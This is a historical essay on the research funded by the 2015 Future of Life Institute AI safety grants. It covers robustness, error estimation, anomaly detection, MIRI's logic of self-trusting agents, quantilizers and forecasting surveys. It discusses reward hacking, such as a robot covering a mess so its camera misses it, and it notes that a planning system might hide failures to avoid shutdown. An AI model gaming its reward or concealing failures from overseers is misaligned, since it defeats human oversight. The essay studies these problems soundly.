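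One of the three aims of Liang's project, according to its summary on the Future of Life Institute's website, was robustness to a changed context. Liang proposed choosing the model with the best worst-case result across a range of conditions. For example, driving model A might misread 2 percent of images in sunshine and 30 percent in snow, while model B misreads 5 percent and 8 percent. If 95 percent of the training images show sunshine, A has a lower average error than B (3.4 percent compared with 5.2 percent), but B is safer if nobody knows how much snow the car will encounter.

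Liang also wanted models to learn the process that produced the data. A model can match every label in its training data for the wrong reason. For instance, if most of the sick patients come from one hospital, the model may label images by recognizing that hospital's scanner. Finally, Liang wanted systems to detect their own failures in use by testing whether the assumptions behind their training still held, and to switch to a cautious fallback if they did not.

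In his summary, Dietterich called the danger "unknown unknowns". Early AI researchers studied problems such as chess, where the programmer could describe the game completely. Since the 1980s, researchers had used probabilities to represent known uncertainties, such as whether a pedestrian will cross. An unknown unknown is missing from the system's model, such as a kangaroo in front of a car whose designers thought only of deer and dogs. Dietterich planned systems that would first rule out unsafe actions, then choose the most useful of the rest, and request human help when they encountered something unfamiliar. These systems would also need to observe more than their task required, because they could not detect changes in things they did not measure.

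### Estimating errors without the answers

Jacob Steinhardt, one of Liang's doctoral students, worked with him on the second hospital's problem of finding out how accurate a model is on new data when nobody has the correct answers. This is impossible without some assumption, because the correct answers could be anything. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016), Steinhardt and Liang showed that one assumption about independence is enough.

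A simple version of the idea, which goes back to work by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979, shows why. Three programs check patients for a disease, one using a scan, one a blood test and one a list of symptoms. Each is equally accurate for sick and healthy patients, and a mistake by one program does not make a mistake by another more likely. Nobody knows how accurate the programs are, but the staff can count how often each pair agrees. The scan and blood programs agree on 74 percent of patients, the scan and symptom programs on 66 percent, and the blood and symptom programs on 62 percent.

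Two programs with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If c = 2a − 1 measures how much better than a coin toss a program is, this simplifies to

c₁c₂ = 2 × agreement − 1

The three products are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the scan program,

c₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) ÷ 0.24 = 0.64

so c₁ is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90 percent. The same calculation gives 80 percent for the blood program and 70 percent for the symptom program. With only two programs there would be one equation and two unknowns, which is why the method needs three.

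Steinhardt and Liang extended this reasoning to models that give every possible label a score, as most modern systems do. They assumed that the input x splits into three parts, or "views", x₁, x₂ and x₃, which are independent of one another once the correct label y is fixed. They also assumed that the loss, a number measuring how wrong the model is, has the form

L = A(x) − f₁(x₁, y) − f₂(x₂, y) − f₃(x₃, y)

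Each f is the score that one view gives to the label y. A depends only on the input, so anyone can average it without knowing the labels. The new data may look nothing like the training data. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the unlabeled examples. Average the scores from each view, and the products of scores from two views and from all three.
2. Find how common each label is (πⱼ for label j) and a table Mᵥ for each view v that would together produce these averages. The entry in row i and column j of the table is the average score that the view gives label i when the correct label is j. Independence turns the averages into enough equations to solve for these unknowns.
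3. Match the groups found in step 2 to the names of the labels, choosing the match that gives the lowest loss.
4. Calculate the expected loss as the average of A minus the sum, over all labels and views, of πⱼ × Mᵥ(j, j).

Step 3 is necessary because agreement alone cannot identify the labels. In the hospital example, c₁ = −0.8 also solves the equation, which would mean that all three programs usually give the wrong answer. Steinhardt and Liang therefore had to assume that the model is at least roughly right about which label is which.

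They proved that the number of unlabeled examples needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the estimated tables and label frequencies, so halving ε takes four times as much data. The number does not depend on how many parameters the model has, but it rises when one label is very rare or when the views contain little information about the label.

The experiment used images made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image combined three random pictures of the same digit, with each picture supplying every third pixel. The researchers trained a model on 10,000 of these images, then distorted 10,000 test images by increasing amounts, changing each pixel's brightness according to its distance from the center. The method estimated the model's loss accurately across the whole range of distortion. The usual check measures error on undistorted images, so its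 result stays the same however distorted the new images are.

Steinhardt and Liang also used the method to retrain the model on unlabeled images. This made the model slightly worse when the distortion was small, but when the distortion was large, the retrained model did about as well as one trained with the correct labels for the distorted images.

The main weakness is the independence assumption, which Steinhardt and Liang satisfied in the experiment by building each image from three separate pictures. Real data rarely has this structure. For example, people write the digit 4 in more than one way, and the style affects every part of the image. Their method could allow for this if the model's scores also distinguished the styles, but they left open what happens when views are partly dependent for other reasons.

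The estimate can be badly wrong if the programs' errors are not independent. If the three hospital programs all relied on the same faulty patient records and made identical mistakes, they would always agree, and the calculation would put their accuracy at 100 percent even if each was right only 70 percent of the time. Unusual conditions are likely to cause such shared mistakes (smoke can block all of a car's cameras at once), so the method may fail when people most need it.

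### Answering only when sure

A system can also be safer if it declines to answer some questions. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) gives the example of someone asking how many painkillers to take, where "don't know" is better than a wrong number. The system it describes translated questions about American geography into database queries. It considered every mapping of words to query terms that fitted its training examples, and answered only if all of them gave the same translation.

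Suppose the system has been trained on translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". More than one dictionary fits these examples, but all that fit give the same translation of "area of Ohio", because its words are those of "area of Iowa" plus "cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa". Their translations of "population of Ohio" differ, since no example contains the word "population", so the system outputs "don't know". There are infinitely many dictionaries to check, but Khani and colleagues proved that comparing two suitably random ones is enough.

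The system is always right when it answers, provided that the correct dictionary is among those it considers. On a standard set of 280 test questions, it produced complete queries for 59 percent, and all were correct, even though real language did not fully meet the assumption. The best ordinary system got 91.1 percent right but had no way to flag its wrong answers. Khani and colleagues suggested using their system as a first filter and passing the remaining questions to people.

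### Rare patterns and new categories

Dietterich's group studied anomaly detection, which means finding cases produced by an unusual process, such as a break-in among ordinary computer activity. *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection* (2016), by Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues including Dietterich, shows how much data a detector needs.

Their detector flags a case if it fits any rare pattern. A pattern is a yes-or-no property, such as a measurement falling within a certain range. Detailed patterns are less common than simple ones, so the detector compares the share of real data that fits a pattern, P, with the share that would fit if the data were spread evenly, U. A pattern is rare if P/U is at most τ, a threshold the user sets. With τ = 0.1, a pattern that would cover 10 percent of evenly spread data is rare if it covers at most 1 percent of the real data.

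Siddiqui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the detector flags every case with a pattern at or below τ and accepts every case whose patterns are all above τ + ε. It may do either with cases in between. For a finite number of patterns H, this guarantee holds if the number of training examples N satisfies

N ≥ 2/(ε²U²) × ln(2H/δ)

where U is now the smallest even-spread share of any pattern. With U = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a thousand patterns require about 8,500 examples and a million patterns about 14,000. A detector can therefore watch for a thousand times as many patterns with only about 65 percent more data. This helps explain why existing detectors had worked well with little data, even when each case had many measurements.

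They tested the detector on three standard datasets, each with about 58,000 to 286,000 records, of which 0.9 to 5 percent were anomalies. They varied the number of training examples from 16 to 32,768. Performance changed little beyond about 1,000 examples, even on the dataset with 50 measurements per record. The detector matched or beat Isolation Forest, one of the best existing methods, on two datasets and did slightly worse on the third.

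The guarantee covers rare cases, not dangerous ones, so the detector flags harmless oddities and misses dangerous cases that look ordinary. The experiments showed signs of this mismatch. On one dataset the simplest patterns worked best however much data the detector had, and on another an alternative way of scoring cases got worse as the data increased. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that the statistically rare cases were not always the ones the datasets labeled as anomalies.

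The group later studied how to detect "aliens", its term for objects from categories absent from the training data. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) presented a way to guarantee the share of aliens a system would catch. The method needs a set of examples from familiar categories, an unlabeled set that mixes such examples with aliens, and an upper limit on the share of aliens in the unlabeled set.

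Comparing the two sets makes it possible to calculate what share of the aliens an alarm catches. Suppose aliens make up 10 percent of the mixed set, and an alarm flags 5 percent of the familiar examples and 13 percent of the mixed ones. Familiar objects account for 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 of those 13 percentage points. The other 8.5 come from the aliens, which are 10 percent of the set, so the alarm catches 85 percent of them. In practice nobody may know the upper limit on the aliens' share, so Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues tested nine ways of estimating that share in a later journal version.

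Siddiqui and colleagues credited DARPA as well as the Future of Life Institute, and Khani and colleagues also credited the National Science Foundation. The institute had tried to avoid work that such agencies would fund, but it did not succeed with these two groups. Dietterich and Fern had co-written a set of anomaly-detection benchmarks in 2013, before the competition existed. The grant probably let them do more of this research and connect it to AI safety, but they would likely have continued it anyway.

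### A workshop in New York

The clearest contribution to field-building was "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a workshop held in New York on 23 June 2016 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings. ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists it as one of twelve that day. Steinhardt organized it with Liang, Dietterich, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, and Adrian Weller of Cambridge. Established professors were now running a scientific meeting with MIRI, one of the small institutes.

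The call for papers, *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), borrowed the open letter's phrase "robust and beneficial" but did not mention superintelligence. It invited work on robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs, adaptation to large changes, and ways for people to monitor large systems and intervene. Researchers who had never thought about AI safety could submit papers on any of these topics.

Open Philanthropy reported that the grants program had supported the workshop, which it thought had helped build the field. It also disclosed that Steinhardt was one of its technical advisers. A second workshop took place in December 2016 at NIPS, another leading conference. CSER, which co-sponsored it, counted 29 papers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, from Russell's project, joined the organizers. A third workshop under the same name followed at ICML in 2017. Workshop papers usually face an easier review than main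 conference papers, but the workshops gave students a reason to work on the subject and somewhere to present their results.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the most influential publication connected with these researchers, appeared in the same month as the New York workshop. It set out five research problems about accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behavior caused by poor design. Its authors included Steinhardt, Christiano, and Amodei of Google Brain, who had served on the grants review panel. The other three were Chris Olah and Dan Mané, also of Google Brain, and John Schulman of OpenAI.

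They illustrated each problem with an office cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest route |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess so that its camera no longer detects it |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it cannot keep asking people what they want to keep |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet to see what happens |
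| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning methods in an office |

Amodei and colleagues cited the open letter and the priorities document but took a different approach. They wrote about current machine learning and proposed experiments researchers could start at once, because they thought discussing extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal, could lead to needless and imprecise speculation. For distributional shift, they suggested training a speech recognizer on a standard dataset and requiring its confidence to match its accuracy on noisy or accented speech. Some of them had seen recognizers trained on clean speech make confident mistakes on noisy recordings.

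The paper also cited results from the 2015 grants: Steinhardt and Liang on estimating errors, Khani and colleagues on identifying what a model is unsure about, and the work of Russell's and Evans's groups on learning preferences.

According to the paper's acknowledgments, Christiano's grant from the institute supported most of his work on it. He did the rest as a contractor for Theiss Research and at OpenAI. The acknowledgments list no grant for Steinhardt, whose award from the institute was for a summer program. The other four of the six authors worked for companies, so the institute directly financed only a small share of the paper.

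The San Juan conference may have mattered more than the grant money. Of the nine people whom Amodei and colleagues thanked for detailed feedback, four (Legg, Norvig, Sutskever and Krakovna) had attended the conference or helped organize it. But Amodei was already interested in safety when he reviewed the grant applications, and he and his co-authors might have written a similar paper without the conference or the grants.

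The five problems became a common way to divide up the subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) described the list as commonly cited and compared three of its problems with failures of real systems. Raji and Dobbe looked for aspects of those failures that the categories did not adequately cover. Because the list is based on where the design process went wrong, it can overlook how organizations buy, use and supervise a system.

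### From guarantees to large language models

Steinhardt has stayed in AI safety. He finished his doctorate in 2018, joined the faculty at Berkeley, and in 2024 co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems. His doctoral students at Berkeley included Dan Hendrycks, who had worked with Dietterich's group on detecting inputs from categories absent from the training data. Hendrycks later co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization.

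In 2021 Hendrycks, Steinhardt, Schulman and Nicholas Carlini wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", a new list of research problems. Two of its main topics, robustness and monitoring, had also been themes of the 2016 workshop. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, cites the 2021 paper alongside "Concrete Problems" and the priorities document.

Liang moved toward evaluating large models. In 2021 he became the founding director of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which studies large general-purpose systems such as language models. The center's public evaluation, HELM, measures both accuracy and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Dietterich, now an emeritus professor, continued to work on anomaly detection. In a talk at Carnegie Mellon University, Dietterich (2020) presented the 2016 theory as one part of a larger program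 that included finding faulty sensors in a network of weather stations.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is now a common topic in machine learning research, but the 2016 guarantees do not apply to today's language models. Nobody can list every interpretation of language that fits a model's training data, as Khani and colleagues' method requires, or split a typical question into three independent views. It is also hard to say what counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. Developers instead train models to express uncertainty and test how often they do. This reduces confident mistakes but does not guarantee that a model will detect every question it cannot answer.

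## Mathematical foundations for self-improving agents: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its rivals

Unlike Liang and Dietterich, who already worked at universities when they applied for their grants, MIRI was not part of a university, so its grant tested whether the competition could bring outside work into academic research. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) lists the grant as $250,000 over three years, to pay for workshops and a few person-years of research. That is about $83,000 a year, or roughly a tenth of what MIRI had spent in 2014.

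Benja Fallenstein, a research fellow at MIRI, led the project. Two other grant winners also worked on how to trust a machine that improves itself. Ramana Kumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge University, received $36,750 to turn some of MIRI's ideas into working software. Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, received $196,650 for an approach based on the view that MIRI's methods could not work.

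### Studying agents that nobody can build yet

Fallenstein's proposal compared the project to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the equation for a rocket's motion in 1903, long before anyone could build a spacecraft. MIRI would similarly study simple mathematical models of very capable AI systems. The comparison is somewhat flattering, because Tsiolkovsky knew the physical laws that any rocket would obey, whereas nobody in 2015 knew how advanced AI would work. In *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein*, Revathi Kumar (2016) acknowledged that research done this early might turn out to be irrelevant.

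The project had three main aims. The first was to model corrigible agents, which accept correction. MIRI's test case was an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no reason to prevent or cause the press. The second aim was to describe agents that are part of the world they reason about. Standard models treat an agent like a chess player, who sits outside the board, but a real program runs on a computer that its own actions can affect. The third aim was to explain how agents that can reason about one another could cooperate.

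MIRI had planned this work before it won the grant. Soares and Fallenstein had already listed most of the problems in a research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI also had other donors, so it would probably have done much of the research anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

### Why a proof-based agent cannot trust its successor

Suppose an agent uses a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for arithmetic. It acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is now considering whether to build a more capable successor that would follow the same rule. The difficulty arises in four steps:

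1. The agent cannot predict each of the successor's actions, since the successor is better at finding good ones. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in T that each action is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the agent must show that these actions really will be safe. It therefore needs to prove, in T, the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if T proves "if T proves S, then S", T also proves S itself.
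4. T can therefore prove the principle only for actions that it can already prove safe directly. If T proved it for every statement, it would also prove it for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. A system that proves a contradiction proves everything, including that every dangerous action is safe.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S". If we add the assumption that S is false, the enlarged system can prove that T does not prove S. The enlarged system is inconsistent only if T proves S, so it has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which means that T proves S.

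An agent that relies on proofs alone cannot, in general, prove that its successor is safe, even though the successor may be. It must therefore either refuse a useful improvement or accept one without proof. LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this problem the Löbian obstacle, and calls an agent that keeps producing similar or slightly better versions of itself a "tiling" agent.

Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. Andrew Critch of MIRI studied programs that read each other's code, where each cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will cooperate. For two such programs, one can prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate". A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length turns this into a proof that both cooperate, which each program finds and acts on by cooperating. According to Revathi Kumar, this was the first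 such result for actual programs, since earlier ones assumed idealized agents with abilities that no computer can have.

### Ramana Kumar's robots

Logicians had proposed partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle, but only on paper. Ramana Kumar and Fallenstein wanted to find out whether the details worked in software and how hard they were to program. They presented their progress at the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar conference in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (2017).

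One of these solutions uses a descending series of formal systems. An agent using system T₁₀₀ can prove that whatever T₉₉ proves is true, an agent using T₉₉ can prove the same about T₉₈, and so on. Each agent can therefore trust a successor that uses the next system down. But each successor's system is weaker than its creator's, and the series eventually runs out. An alternative called model polymorphism leaves the system's number as a variable instead of fixing it at a value such as 100, so that agents in different generations can use the same form of argument.

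Kumar and Fallenstein tried to build an agent for Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can inspect, program, construct and destroy other robots. A complicated "suggester" in the agent proposed a command, together with a proof that the command was no worse than a safe default. A simple "verifier" checked the proof and carried out the default if the proof failed. People would then need to trust only the verifier, however strange the suggester became. Kumar and Fallenstein wanted the agent to be able to replace itself with another of the same design and prove the replacement safe, for example by proving that it would never let a particular robot be destroyed.

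They did not finish the agent. By January 2017 they had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the agent and part of a proof that the design was correct. One difficulty was that every proof from the suggester had to contain its own copy of Botworld, the agent's goal and the machinery for model polymorphism, and their software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. They estimated that finishing the agent would take another four person-years, on top of more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools.

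The grant was far too small for that, but the estimate was useful because it showed that even a toy version of a self-improving agent that relies on proofs would take years of skilled work. Kumar and Fallenstein also conceded that proofs about real AI systems were premature, because nobody could yet specify precisely what such a system should do. *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Revathi Kumar, 2016) listed two events the project's leader had attended but no publications.

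### Betting on unproved mathematics

An agent that demands proof can do little with a statement it has not yet proved. People can still form reasonable beliefs about such statements. In 2016, for example, most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody had proved it. Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of belief, because it requires anything a statement implies to be at least as probable as the statement itself. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner must be as certain of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, whereas someone who has not calculated the digit would reasonably say 10 percent.

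In a 2015 talk to the American Physical Society, *Beneficial Smarter-than-human Intelligence*, Fallenstein noted that no principled framework existed for this kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues) proposed one in September 2016.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Every day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means the reasoner considers the statement 30 percent likely. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved statements. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

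On any day, the statements proved so far leave open various combinations of true and false for the rest, and a trader's holdings have a value under each combination. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but rise without limit over time. A reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

Suppose a reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5. By day 100 the trader has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day, so the reasoner fails the test.

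The digits of π illustrate the case where no proof is close. If the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for successive large values of n, a trader can keep selling shares. The trader will have to pay out $1 on about one share in ten, so it gains about 5 cents per share on average. Unless some efficient method can predict the digits, the reasoner can stop these losses only by moving its prices toward 10 cents. In the same way, a logical inductor can learn that a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, long before anyone could run the program to check.

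Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can satisfy the criterion. The algorithm combines a growing number of efficient traders into a single "trading firm", giving each a limited budget. On day n it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the firm's total gain cannot exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too, so no efficient trader can exploit them.

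The market can price statements about itself, such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". That statement is true at 40 cents, so traders should buy, and false at 60 cents, so they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues required every trader to change its orders gradually as prices change, which guarantees that a stable price exists.

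The logical induction result is relevant to the Löbian obstacle because a logical inductor learns to trust its own future beliefs, which is difficult for an agent that relies only on proofs. However, a logical inductor only forms beliefs and does not choose actions or build successors, so the result did not show that a self-improving agent would remain safe.

No one can use the algorithm in practice, either. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and its running time "abysmal". It searches through possible prices by brute force and cannot direct its computation toward a particular question. They also proved that no computer program can calculate, for every provable statement, how long a logical inductor will take to assign it a high probability. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any given statement has a proof, which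 is known to be impossible.

Their acknowledgments list no funding other than the Future of Life Institute's grant. This result has the best claim to lasting value of any from Fallenstein's project, because it offered a precise answer to a question that philosophers and mathematicians had discussed for decades.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, also of MIRI, worked on the more practical question of how to limit the damage when a system's goal is slightly wrong. For example, a program that must make as much money as possible on the stock market might cause a crash if that were the most profitable plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes Taylor's alternative, a "quantilizer". It starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a human trader might take, each with a probability. It ranks them by how well they serve the goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of these at random.

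Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely trading plans. One would cause a crash that costs other people $1 billion, and the others are harmless. The crash plan is also the most profitable.

| How the plan is chosen | Chance of the crash | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 plans | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 (best 100 plans) | 1 in 100 | $10 million |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 (best 10 plans) | 1 in 10 | $100 million |
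| Most profitable plan | Certain | $1 billion |

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let γ(a) be the ordinary probability of action a, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. By keeping only a fraction q of the ordinary actions, the quantilizer raises the probability of any action to at most γ(a)/q. Adding up over all actions gives

expected harm ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × ordinary expected harm

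With q = 0.1, expected harm is at most ten times the ordinary level, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also showed that quantilizers are the best strategies with this kind of guarantee.

The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary actions are. If human traders often cause crashes, ten times the ordinary harm may be a disaster. The guarantee also weakens when a system makes many decisions. If a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make that sequence up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as usual. MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

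*Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that an operator can keep lowering q to get better results, with no warning of when the risk becomes too high. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI had argued that a quantilizer would rarely hand its work to a system that maximizes its goal if few people would do so. That argument is reasonable while building such systems is unusual, but it fails once ordinary developers build them routinely.

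Researchers outside MIRI took up the idea. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies it to a system whose reward signal is sometimes wrong, like the cleaning robot with the covered camera. The system explores every situation, then picks one at random from those with a high apparent reward. If 200 situations appear good and four of them are errors, it ends up in a bad one 2 percent of the time. A system that always chose the highest apparent reward could end up in one every time. Shane Legg and Viktoriya Krakovna were among the co-authors, so the idea was still among people close to the San Juan conference.

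Chatbot developers now use a related restraint. When they train a model on human preferences, they usually penalize it for moving too far from its original behavior. This method comes from a separate line of research and does not provide Taylor's guarantee.

### Steunebrink's case against proofs

Steunebrink thought mathematical proof was the wrong tool for self-improving machines. He gave three reasons in his project summary on the Future of Life Institute's website. Proofs depend on idealized assumptions about the world. Because of Löb's theorem, systems that rely on proofs gradually lose trust in their successors. And finding a change that is both useful and provably good takes either extraordinary foresight or an impossibly long search.

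He proposed "experience-based AI" instead. Such a system starts with a small program, or "seed", and changes itself in many tiny, reversible steps. It keeps the changes that work in practice and drops the rest, without trying to prove in advance that a change is good. Human teachers set it lessons and tests, and decide after each test whether to continue, repeat the lesson or redesign the system. In *About Understanding and Values*, Steunebrink proposed testing understanding at four increasingly demanding levels: whether the system can predict something, use it to achieve goals, explain it and re-create it.

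Ramana Kumar's experience supports Steunebrink's point about the effort involved, since four more person-years would have produced only one provably safe robot in a simulated grid. But a system that passes every test can still fail in a situation nobody tested, a weakness that proofs were supposed to remove. Worse, according to a workshop description reproduced in Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (2016), a system capable of planning may have a reason to hide failures that would lead people to shut it down.

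Steunebrink's approach also needed idealized assumptions. His argument that such systems would keep improving assumes that the world is "not too deceptive and adversarial". He wanted a system's values to become fixed after an early period of teaching, so that even people could not easily make it violate them. This would protect good values from misuse, but it would also protect any bad values the teachers had missed. Fallenstein's group instead wanted an agent that would let people correct it at any stage.

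The project produced little that others could use. Of the four publications listed in October 2016, one was a technical report from 2013, two years before the grant, and the other three appeared at a single conference on artificial general intelligence. The requirements for teaching a system ethical values were still unpublished. Companies now judge their AI systems mainly by testing them, as Steunebrink recommended, but these systems are large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data rather than programs grown from a seed.

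### The 2016 colloquium and the academic response

Supporters and critics of proofs met at the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, which MIRI hosted in Berkeley from 27 May to 17 June 2016. Russell's project also listed this three-week series of talks and weekend workshops among its activities. Ramana Kumar took part, and Steunebrink presented his method as a line of reasoning "in parallel to formal methods", a milder position than the one in his grant application. One weekend workshop dealt with systems that fail in ways people can detect, and another with how to specify what people want. MIRI also held smaller workshops on self-reference in April and on logic and probability in August.

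Some of MIRI's work reached academic conferences. Taylor presented quantilizers at an AAAI workshop in early 2016. That year, Taylor and Fallenstein published a paper with Jan Leike at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, an established conference, on how agents can reason about other agents as complex as themselves. Leike later worked with Christiano on learning from human preferences. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) presented a shorter version of logical induction to specialists in the theory of knowledge and rationality in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.

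Funders disagreed about the value of this work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". Its view improved after an outstanding machine learning researcher reviewed the logical induction paper very favorably, and in 2017 it awarded MIRI another $3.75 million over three years.

Few academics took up MIRI's research agenda. "Logical Induction" had five authors, all of whom worked at MIRI, and most computer scientists were turning to deep learning, where these results had no direct use. The grant did more to bring MIRI's staff into contact with academics than to establish MIRI's subject at universities.

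### After MIRI changed direction

In 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Two years later it reported that its private research program had largely failed. In January 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments stopped the development of more powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares made that case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

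Others have continued the work on self-trust. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) studied agents that rely on probabilities instead of proofs. Researchers had known since 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block such agents, but this did not show that the agents would preserve their own design. Demski and colleagues sketched conditions under which agents that maximize expected value would do so.

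One of these conditions is that the agent knows which action its future self will consider best. This is demanding because the future self may be more capable. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of notes that builds on the 2025 paper, relaxes this condition by allowing the agent's prediction to be off by a small amount, ε. The agent may then prefer to change its own design, but it expects to gain at most ε from doing so. The problem disappears only if ε shrinks to zero as the agent learns, and the notes do not prove that it will.

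## Forecasting and policy: AI Impacts and the Oxford-Cambridge strategy center

MIRI studied machines that nobody could yet build, so the urgency of its work depended on when people would be able to build them and what governments and companies would do by then. Two other grants paid for research on these questions. AI Impacts, a small research project co-founded by Katja Grace, received $49,310 to study the timing. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge policy research center.

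### A part-time researcher

According to Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, the smaller grant of $49,310 and a further $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

The project summary on the Future of Life Institute's website describes two pieces of research. AI Impacts estimated how much computing the brain does in traversed edges per second, a supercomputer benchmark that measures how fast a machine can follow the links in a large network. The estimate would help predict when hardware would be powerful enough to run something as complex as a brain. AI Impacts also collected cases of abrupt progress in other technologies. If such jumps are common, AI might also improve suddenly and leave people less time to prepare.

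AI Impacts also planned several new projects that the summary does not name. The summary also omits the group's best-known work, a survey of machine learning researchers.

### The 2016 survey

Bostrom had already run a similar survey with Müller in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They asked experts when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was a 50 percent chance by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

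Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used a more demanding definition, under which "high-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the NIPS or ICML conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21 percent) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016.

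Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 10 percent after nine years, in 2025, and 50 percent after 45 years, in 2061.

An average like this can hide a lot of disagreement. If one researcher gives a 90 percent chance by 2040 and another gives 10 percent, the average is 50 percent, even though neither researcher believes that. In the survey, the average for researchers who took their first degree in Asia reached 50 percent at 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who studied in North America.

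The 2016 survey also measured opinions about safety, and did so better than the open letter's signatures, because the team chose whom to ask. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, "e.g., human extinction". Respondents also read an excerpt from Russell's argument about the dangers of highly advanced AI. About 70 percent thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 percent thought working on that problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Nearly half wanted society to give research on AI's risks a higher priority.

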